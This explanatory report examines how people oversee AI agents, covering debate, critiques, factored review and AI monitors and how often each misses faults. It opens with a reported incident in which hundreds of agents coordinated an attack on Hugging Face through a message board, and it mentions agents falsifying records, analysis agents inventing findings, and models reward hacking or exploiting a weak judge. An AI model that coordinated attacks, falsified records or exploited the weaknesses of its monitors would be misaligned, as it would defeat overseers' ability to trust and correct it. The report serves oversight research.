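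AI agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand and found serious mistakes. One analysis agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

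They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. METR says that an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. The reconstruction is useful, but people had to take much of it on trust.

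### When agents communicate

Having many agents is enough to make supervision harder, because the coverage ratio falls as they produce more work. But sampling still helps if the agents work separately. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of making an error, a person can expect about ten errors, and a random sample of outputs gives a fair estimate of the error rate. Each error also stays in one agent's work.

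Now suppose all 1,000 agents rely on one agent's answer, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. The average is still ten errors, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand. A hundred sampled outputs that agree are then no better evidence than one. Copies of the same model can also share a mistake without exchanging messages, so real teams often fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors.

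In the Hugging Face incident, what an agent did depended heavily on what other agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. If one of them failed as a result, a supervisor who looked only at that agent's result would have seen an ordinary failure.

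The main obstacle to stopping the attack may have been finding the board and understanding what its messages meant together, rather than slow human reactions. The board had been active for more than two days before the attack began in earnest, so someone who knew about it would have had time to act. A reviewer faces a similar problem with a delocalised defect, which they can find only by connecting two files. The board later helped investigators because it recorded in one place how hundreds of agents had influenced one another.

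Agents that work together can fail to correct a mistake even after evidence of it appears. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the mistaken information or decision. The study covered only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct one another, and a language model did the classification.

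The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through a run, long before the visible failure. A person who waits for an agent to report trouble will therefore often step in when other work already depends on the mistake. An early check of the assumptions that many agents share could prevent more damage than the same time spent reviewing one agent's finished output.

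## Knowledge, expertise and learning from experience

A person has to know the subject to check an assumption that many agents share, and mastering a new subject takes people years.

### How long expertise takes

Hospitals count how many colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel) each doctor has done, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to become an expert. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) classed doctors with fewer than 500 colonoscopies as trainees and those with more than 2,000 as experts. A doctor who does ten a week for 48 weeks a year needs just over four years to reach 2,000. Doctors keep learning after they pass these thresholds, but the thresholds show how much practice researchers expect of an expert in a single procedure.

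Research specialties can be even narrower. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and think one expert might often struggle to attempt all those in a single area. One problem, about black holes, took an author of a closely related paper about a day. The researchers estimate that before modern AI agents, only a few experts could have solved it, and they would have needed several days.

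A check that spans several fields therefore needs several people, and they have to combine what they know. Dividing a review by expertise can otherwise hide a fault, as dividing it by file can. In the refund example, suppose the programmer knows that the function now returns cents but doesn't know which unit the tax report uses. An accountant knows that the report uses euros but can't read the code. Each can approve the part they understand, and the mistake will remain unless one of them asks the other about units.

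### Fifty physics calculations

The problems in TheoPhysEval extend known techniques to new cases, and a world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. Chandra and colleagues gave them to five agents without hints, once with web search and once without it:

| Model | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without web search, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
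| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent ran only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which every other model also failed. The task was to find the equation for a given curve, and its wording was slightly imprecise.

Many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers. Most agents did about as well without web search, so Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Astra tackled all 11 areas without a team of specialists, and its answers cost an average of $2.33 each with web search. People would still need the specialists to redo all 50 calculations, which could take up to a day per problem.

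The weaker models made some mistakes that an expert would have noticed at once. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the right paper, but those formulas apply to five dimensions and the problem had four. A physicist from another specialty might miss the error because the citation is relevant and the number looks plausible.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

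A reference answer is the answer that examiners treat as correct. It works well when it is much more reliable than the answers being marked. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, errors are independent, and two wrong answers never agree. A model that gets 40% of problems wrong will differ from the reference on 43% of them, and will be right in only 7% of those disagreements. A model that gets 2% wrong will differ on 6.9%, and will be right in 71% of those disagreements. The same reference answers are therefore more likely to be wrong when a stronger model disagrees with them.

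With a strong model, a reference answer is more like a second opinion. If the two disagree, that is a reason to go back to the specialist and examine both solutions. A developer who skips this step and trains a model on faulty reference answers will penalise the model for correct answers.

An answer that matches the reference answer can also be wrong, and examiners have little reason to recheck it. Two people working separately are unlikely to reach the same wrong number in a long calculation. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a model's answer and the reference answer could contain the same mistake.

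### Errors that experts miss

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested how well people notice wrong ratings by an AI judge. The judge, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored the videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each score. They had been told the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

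After screening out unsuitable cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors. The raters caught 44% of them, which meant rating their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the scores that the AI had got right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest possible on the five-point scoring scale.

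Those rates would produce many false alarms if errors were rare. If 5% of the AI's scores were wrong, only about 19% of the raters' objections would be justified, so a manager who followed up every objection would mostly be rechecking correct scores.

Some of the misses may have been differences of opinion, since teaching quality is partly a matter of taste and the raters agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores. Also, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. However, the raters' overall ability to tell planted scores from correct ones hardly changed when Dong and colleagues set the reference scores in four other ways.

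The missed errors also did less damage than you would expect from the catch rate, because the raters had already formed their own view. They kept their original score in 79% of the cases with a planted error. A programmer who sees an agent's change before thinking about the problem has no earlier view to rely on.

The researchers left out errors that a rater could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video, so the 44% doesn't show how well people do without the necessary expertise. A real error in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, gives some idea. The video said that DNA is copied during the first stage of division, when it is actually copied before division starts. The AI judge noticed this, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. Even so, the AI judge could not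 replace a biologist, because it scored factual accuracy 0.83 points too high on average.

People who lack expertise in a subject may judge work by superficial signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. The paper says that experts also over-rely on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a developer may be at greater risk than a beginner because much of the code looks familiar.

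### Models that learn through notes

People keep learning from their work, which GPT-5 could not do in 2025. It scored zero for long-term memory storage in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. This category covers linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of stories and events, and repeating material exactly after a delay. A model with this ability could, for example, remember a user's correction and apply it in later sessions without a reminder.

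Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute the zero to how developers build models. Training sets a model's parameters, which then stay fixed during use. A long context window can imitate memory for a while, but Khoja and Hiscott consider this impractical over weeks or months. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described models as largely static once deployed. It proposed adding a sleep phase, in which a model integrates new facts while limiting catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new.

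In the meantime, agents learn mainly through notes that the surrounding software keeps for them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning by either route with one formula:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is what the software stores outside the model, e is the new experience and U is the update method. In most current agents, new experience changes s but not θ. The model itself learns nothing, but the software can put a useful note back into the model's context window the next time it is needed.

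Models learn well over a few attempts when they have a record of the earlier ones. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 text games with hidden rules that they could not have learned in training. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch but not by working hard. Over runs of five or ten attempts, Claude Opus 5's average score fell by 5.1 points from the first few attempts to the last few when it had no record of earlier attempts, and rose by 11.4 points when it had the full record.

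The best agents come close to the best people on these games. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average best score of 80.1, and Opus 5 reached 81.8 in Claude Code. The best human players averaged 84.3, but that figure counts only the top student out of 21 to 30 in each game, while the agents' figures are averages over three trials. The top three students in each game averaged 79.1. Agents with good memory software no longer score zero, at least over a handful of attempts.

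Longer professional work is harder. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the agent maintains an old processor design. In the first assignment it finds that a bug fix needs a signal the design lacks, and in the third it has to use that finding to adapt the fix. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

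These low figures reflect strict scoring as well as learning. To pass an assignment, an agent had to satisfy every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items. An agent that satisfied each item 97% of the time would pass only 44% of assignments if its errors were independent. Failing one assignment also meant failing all the later ones in that task.

### Lessons that are wrong

An agent's notes can also preserve a mistake. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one combination failed, and the memory software added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier attempts gave better results than four methods that condensed it into lessons or rules, probably because the agent could go back to the evidence. But with Opus 5, two of those methods reached higher best scores than the full record.

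Agents sometimes remember what worked without knowing why. When the characters or layout changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell by more than half, while Opus 5's fell by about 14%. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

A false note is a silent defect that can affect every later task in which the agent uses it. If the shop's agent records that "the reports convert cents to euros themselves", it may repeat the tax-report mistake for months. The programmer should therefore review the agent's notes as well as its code, especially after the agent has made a mistake. She can at least read and correct the notes. If developers instead store what a model learns in its parameters, such errors will be harder to find, and a test from last month will be a less reliable guide to how the model behaves today.

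### What a checker remembers

The programmer may know things about the shop that no model could have learned in training. She may remember that a supplier's system failed the last time someone changed a currency unit, or that the accountant copies totals from the tax report into the tax return without checking them. She can use this knowledge to decide where to look and to judge how much harm a mistake could do.

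An agent can use such facts if someone records them, so the programmer's advantage is mostly in what nobody has written down. Some of that knowledge could become an automatic test, which would still work after she has forgotten the incident or left the company. Her memory is also selective. After one dramatic failure with currency units, she may check units in every change and pay less attention to customer data.

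People may also be more willing to change their approach. In the games where nothing changed between attempts, the top three students varied their actions more than the agents did. After a disappointing attempt, they set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. A checker needs the same flexibility when one way of looking for a fault hasn't worked. But the three students were the best of more than twenty players, so their results are weak evidence about the average person.

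Experience also helps people decide which questions are worth asking. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked to come up with physics problems dwell on details a person might find uninteresting and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. The researchers base this on their own experience and conversations, and acknowledge that others in the field may see it differently.

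### The irony of automation

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's observation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators get less practice as a system does more by itself. The operators' skills and their sense of what the system is doing then fade, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

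One argument is that people who use AI agents spend less time gathering evidence and working through problems, so they get worse at recognising when something is wrong. They then approve more work because its summary sounds confident. If developers train the next model on those approvals, it may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, as Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest. People would then have even less reason to think.

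One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that overseeing agents makes people lose skill.

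Some of their other evidence has the same weakness. They cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. People may well think less while a tool does part of the work, yet still write just as well without it. A test of lost skill has to measure what people can do once the tool is taken away.

### Measuring lost skill in medicine

Colonoscopy offers a way to test whether doctors lose skill when they use AI. Software can highlight possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and hospitals record how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study.

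In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced the software at the end of 2021. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. According to The ASCO Post, the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes them experts by Bernhofer and colleagues' definition.

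However, the two periods fell in different seasons, and the patients may have differed too. Healthcare in Europe reports that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. If the software was helping, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors' own contribution had fallen by more than the software added. These figures can't distinguish between the two. Three months also seems a short time for experts to lose a skill, so they may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something.

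*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the research on this question as inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI software increased detection for doctors at every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. That study shows the benefit of AI while doctors are using it, but provides little evidence about what happens without it.

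So far, the evidence that experienced doctors lose skill is one before-and-after comparison, and a trial points the other way. This is too weak to support the general claim that oversight makes overseers less skilled. But if the effect is real, it matters more for checking AI than for colonoscopy, because a hospital can leave the software on and still benefit overall, whereas a checker's judgement is most valuable when the AI is wrong.

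Checking can also build skill if people find out what they missed. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, for example, fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people also regularly do the underlying work without AI.

The risk may be greater for people who have not yet acquired the skill. Chandra and colleagues note that supervisors might once have given new researchers problems like theirs as a first project. They recommend assigning such problems only as exercises now that an agent can solve them for a few dollars. If employers stop paying beginners to do work that agents do more cheaply, fewer people will get the years of practice they need to check that work later.

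## Aids for human checkers: division of the work, critiques, debate and AI monitors

A person checking an AI agent's work may not have mastered its field, may have too little time to read it, or may lose track of how its parts fit together. Researchers have tried to help by splitting the check among many people, having models criticise or debate the work, and having other models monitor it.

### Splitting a check into small pieces

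Factored cognition means solving a hard mental task by dividing it into parts that people can each do without knowing about the rest. It addresses the limits of working memory and each person's time, since nobody has to keep the whole problem in mind.

Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming puzzles. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then passed notes and code to someone who had not seen it. The relays solved four puzzles in 48 hours of total working time. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and so could have solved at least 32 in the same time. The volunteers were inexperienced and spread across many puzzles, and a practised team might do much better.

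One participant sometimes needed the full ten minutes just to read the problem and what others had tried. Work went best when an earlier participant had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, which had 41 people, a bug in a single line of code survived to the end.

The research organisation Ought (2020) applied the idea to checking. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, supported by smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted the main claim only if the judges accepted every step.

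Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%) with the full argument and with settings chosen afterwards to keep false acceptances low. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, so 69% is close to a best case.

In one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history, and no step checked whether the reviewer was glad about the political statement itself.

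Models also do better when a problem is split into smaller pieces, but they can still get most of the harder ones wrong. EleutherAI had GPT-3, a model from 2020, solve nested sums either directly or one step at a time. Working in steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest sums and from 2% to 17% on sums with three levels of nesting. Deeper sums have more steps, and a mistake in any step can make the final answer wrong.

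Someone still has to choose the pieces and make sure they cover the whole question. The programmer at the online shop could ask one colleague which unit the changed function returns and another which unit the tax report expects. Both would answer quickly and correctly, but to ask the second question she must already suspect that the change affects the tax report.

### Critiques that point to likely faults

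A critique is a model's account of what is wrong with a piece of work. It helps people with limited time, knowledge and attention, because confirming a fault already pointed out is usually much quicker than finding it. In 2022, OpenAI researchers led by William Saunders trained models to criticise summaries, and in 2024 the company introduced CriticGPT, which criticises code. Newer tools also show reviewers which parts of a change to read first.

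*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that points reviewers to passages of code that may need attention. A model proposes passages, then makes a second pass to discard those that fail any of five tests, such as whether the model's claim about the code is correct. The tool ranks the rest by severity and shows the top few with reasons.

The team tested the tool on 298 changes written with AI help, 208 of which contained at least one fault that a human reviewer had raised. At least one of the tool's top five findings was in the right place in 9.8% of the faulty changes, compared with 3.0% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. Someone who read only the passages the new tool highlighted would still have missed the known faults in about nine out of ten faulty changes.

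A lack of warnings from the tool is also weak evidence that a change is sound. The tool commented on 58% of the faulty changes and, judging by the published averages, made no comment on about 62% of the clean ones. If 10% of changes are faulty, a change without comments still has a 7% chance of being faulty. Meta nevertheless lets some authors merge their changes without prior review by a colleague when the tool finds little wrong. Nobody has traced a defect to these changes so far, but developers undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes.

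The test can't show whether the tool finds faults that people overlook, because it counts only faults that people had noticed. Maddila and colleagues also removed faults that a reviewer could not recognise from the change alone. The removed faults include some that reviewers most need help finding, such as an edit missing from a file the agent never opened.

Critiques also take up attention, because a reviewer has to read each comment and decide whether it is right. Security made up 19% of the useful comments by Meta's human reviewers but only 2% of the earlier AI reviewer's comments. About 31% of the AI's comments concerned conventions and best practice, compared with 7% of the human ones. A reviewer also has to keep looking for other problems after confirming one, which may be difficult, since radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to notice others.

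Another part of Meta's tool compares what the developer wanted with what the agent did. One model infers the developer's intention from the conversation with the agent. Another describes the finished code in plain language without seeing that conversation, and a third looks for differences between the two. This could reveal a line of code that sends customers' addresses to an outside server. It would probably not reveal the refund fault, because the agent stored refunds in cents, as the developer intended.

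### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person decides which made the better case. Developers can reward the winner in training. The person doesn't have to read everything or know the whole subject, because each model can win by pointing out the weakest part of the other's argument.

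*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model has written a large change, and a second model claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function line by line. The second disputes a single line, which calls a code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The human judge then only has to check which version the live system runs.

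Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them false, and the debaters keep splitting it in half. A critic who knows which step is false can isolate it in ten splits, leaving the judge one step to check. Irving and colleagues proved that such debates let a judge with little computing power decide very complicated questions if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments on debate, whose results have been less clear-cut. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about long texts. In a 2023 experiment, debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that debates between stronger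 models help weaker judges when the text is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used models as judges and found that when no text was hidden, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

When the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can give the judge new information by quoting it. This may explain much of the difference between these results. The judge is in a similar position to a programmer who hasn't read all the files.

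Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had three turns each, of at most 100 words. The researchers also tried consultancy, votes among several judges, and weaker models as judges:

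| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The people in the debate experiment started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. Debate corrected many of these beliefs, but two in five judges still ended up with the wrong answer. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In a further test, people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which could also be due to chance.

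The adviser in these consultancy sessions argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better by asking Claude Opus 4.5 for its own answer.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weak model as judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, debate training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case in which a leading AI company used debate or a similar method in production.

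### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A critic can show the judge a false step only if the critic can find it. In debates between people about physics questions, the dishonest side could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side could locate the mistake. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments.

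Large numbers give a simple example. A computer can quickly establish that a number with 600 digits is not prime, without finding any of its factors. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater picks a value in the middle of the possible range and argues in two steps:

1. The number has no prime factor below this value.
2. It has no prime factor between this value and its square root.

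If both steps were true, the number would be prime, so one of them must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one without finding the smaller factor, which is far beyond any known method for a number this size. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is sound.

The judge can't tell whether an argument is sound from a few spot checks. Suppose half of the 1,000-step arguments she sees are sound and half contain one false step that neither debater can locate. If she checks 20 random steps in a flawed argument, she has a 2% chance of finding the false one. If all 20 steps she checks are true, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help either, because a critic who has to guess which half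 contains the false step at each of ten splits will reach it in only about one in a thousand debates.

The judge could require each side to write out its whole argument in steps she can check. This removes the problem, but she then has to do the reading that debate was supposed to save her.

### Arguing about probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution, called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. If the prover can't find a wrong probability, the estimator wins.

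In the example with the large number, the estimator can give each of the two steps a probability of 50%. The prover needs both steps to be true, so it has to show that these figures are too low. It can't, because it hasn't located the factor either. The estimator wins without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average with about as much computing power as its opponent.

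But an honest prover with a long, correct argument can lose in the same way. To prevent this, the method needs stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Suppose the estimator gives each of 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true, so that on average one step is false. If the argument needs every step, these figures do not guarantee it any support, because exactly one step could always be false, with each step equally likely to be the false one. If the argument still holds with up to twelve false steps, the chance that it fails is at most 1 in 13, or about 8%, however the errors are related.

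An honest estimator can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable, so the protocol needs stability only to be useful. However, it also rejects some true arguments because they are unstable. For example, an agent's claim that "I have updated every place that uses the refund amount" is unstable because one missed place would make it false. Overlapping tests would make the argument more stable. The agent could recalculate all of last month's reports and show that the totals match the old ones.

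These theorems are about idealised debaters, and they assume that human judgement is right about the small claims at the end of a debate. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Nobody yet knows how many of the questions that matter in practice have stable arguments.

### When assistance helps and when it harms

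A person and a model together can do worse than the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy in decisions and improve quality in content creation. Where people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both, but where the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

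To improve on a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, a checker has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. The teachers who judged an AI's ratings of videos objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a checker overrules its wrong and right answers at those same rates. She would correct 4.4% of all the answers and spoil 9%, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 85.4%.

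Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions outside their knowledge, about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, which was still less often than the model itself.

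In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its work. The lists made no clear difference overall, and experts thought only about 40% of the points would have helped. Ten other people did the research without any AI and were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than any of the 106 freelancers who had AI help.

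The research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who reads that an answer is probably right, then finds that one of its supporting facts is true, may count this as evidence for the whole answer. A programmer who confirms two correct statements in an agent's summary can likewise become too confident in the third.

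Reading the case for more than one answer helps against this bias. In the first study, half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. They were more accurate than the other half when the model was wrong, though not overall.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a larger effect. They asked people to report illegal posts in a simulated social network and to choose the German law that each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single recommendation with a reason. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several laws. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong about one of the two illegal posts that each person saw:

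| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that arguments for and against give better overall results than a single recommendation when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. With a more reliable AI, the single recommendation gives better average results, but its users will approve more of the remaining errors. The 14% threshold is uncertain because the five-point difference in the first row could be due to chance. A checker whose main job is to catch errors should probably use arguments for and against even with a reliable AI, although they take longer.

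### Evidence that a reviewer can look up

The best recent case for giving human checkers assistance comes from court documents. If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule against them by default, but it must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied this work at the Superior Court of Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. The court's lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. At 238 words a minute, they can read about 950 words in that time, but a typical file has 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 approved claims and found that 4% should have failed and another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the award.

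The researchers built an assistant that looks up the relevant pages, extracts quotations and confirms that each one really appears in the file. It then says whether the requirement is met and links its reasons to the quotations. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case, and a random half had the assistant. On average it made them 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, but the benefit varied:

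| Requirement | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |

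The time savings were statistically clear for the five requirements where they ranged from 24% to 34%, and the accuracy gains were clear for the first three. Those three involve searching many pages for a particular fact. The assistant does the searching, and a student can confirm a quoted date in seconds. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study couldn't check answers so quickly, because they had to research an unfamiliar subject to find out whether the model was right.

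The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted one that people working alone would have avoided. With its help, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but the difference may be due to chance.

The assistant helped less when reviewers had to connect facts. To check the chain of owners, they had to follow the debt from one company to the next through several documents. Only six of the reviewed cases had a defect in that chain, and the students found half of them with or without the assistant. A quotation can prove that a fact is in the file, but a reviewer still has to search the file to check that nothing is missing.

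Cutting review time by 25.9% lets the same staff review about 35% more cases. That would be a real help to a court, but a team with only 12% of the review time it needs could still review only about 16% of its work.

### AI monitors and planted errors

An AI monitor is a model that checks an agent's actions or output and flags anything that looks wrong. It takes over the reading and constant attention that people can't sustain. One example is Anthropic's classifier for dangerous commands. Other monitors use tools that translate a model's activations into text.

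The team described earlier can review only 24 of its agents' 200 daily outputs and, checking at random, finds about one of the ten faults. If a monitor flagged 90% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones, it would raise 18 or 19 alarms a day, and the team would have time to review them all. Since the team catches the fault in 80% of the faulty outputs it reviews, it would then find about seven of the ten.

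If the monitor really flags only 30% of the faulty outputs, the team gets 12 or 13 alarms and finds two or three faults. The team may take these lower numbers as a sign that its agents have improved, because it can't tell from the alarms alone whether the agents produced fewer faults or the monitor missed more of them.

A monitor's confidence is not enough reason to accept its verdict either, because people who see only the cases it is unsure about never see its confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines a setup in which people accept an AI judge's confident verdicts and uncertain cases get a further check. It concludes that an automated judge should never decide important matters alone, because it can be confident and wrong.

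A more direct test of a monitor is to plant errors. A checker adds known faults to copies of ordinary outputs, mixes the altered copies with the other outputs and counts how many of them the monitor flags. She doesn't need to understand how the monitor works, because she knows which outputs she changed. If it flags only 6 of 20 planted errors, the team knows that something is wrong with the monitor.

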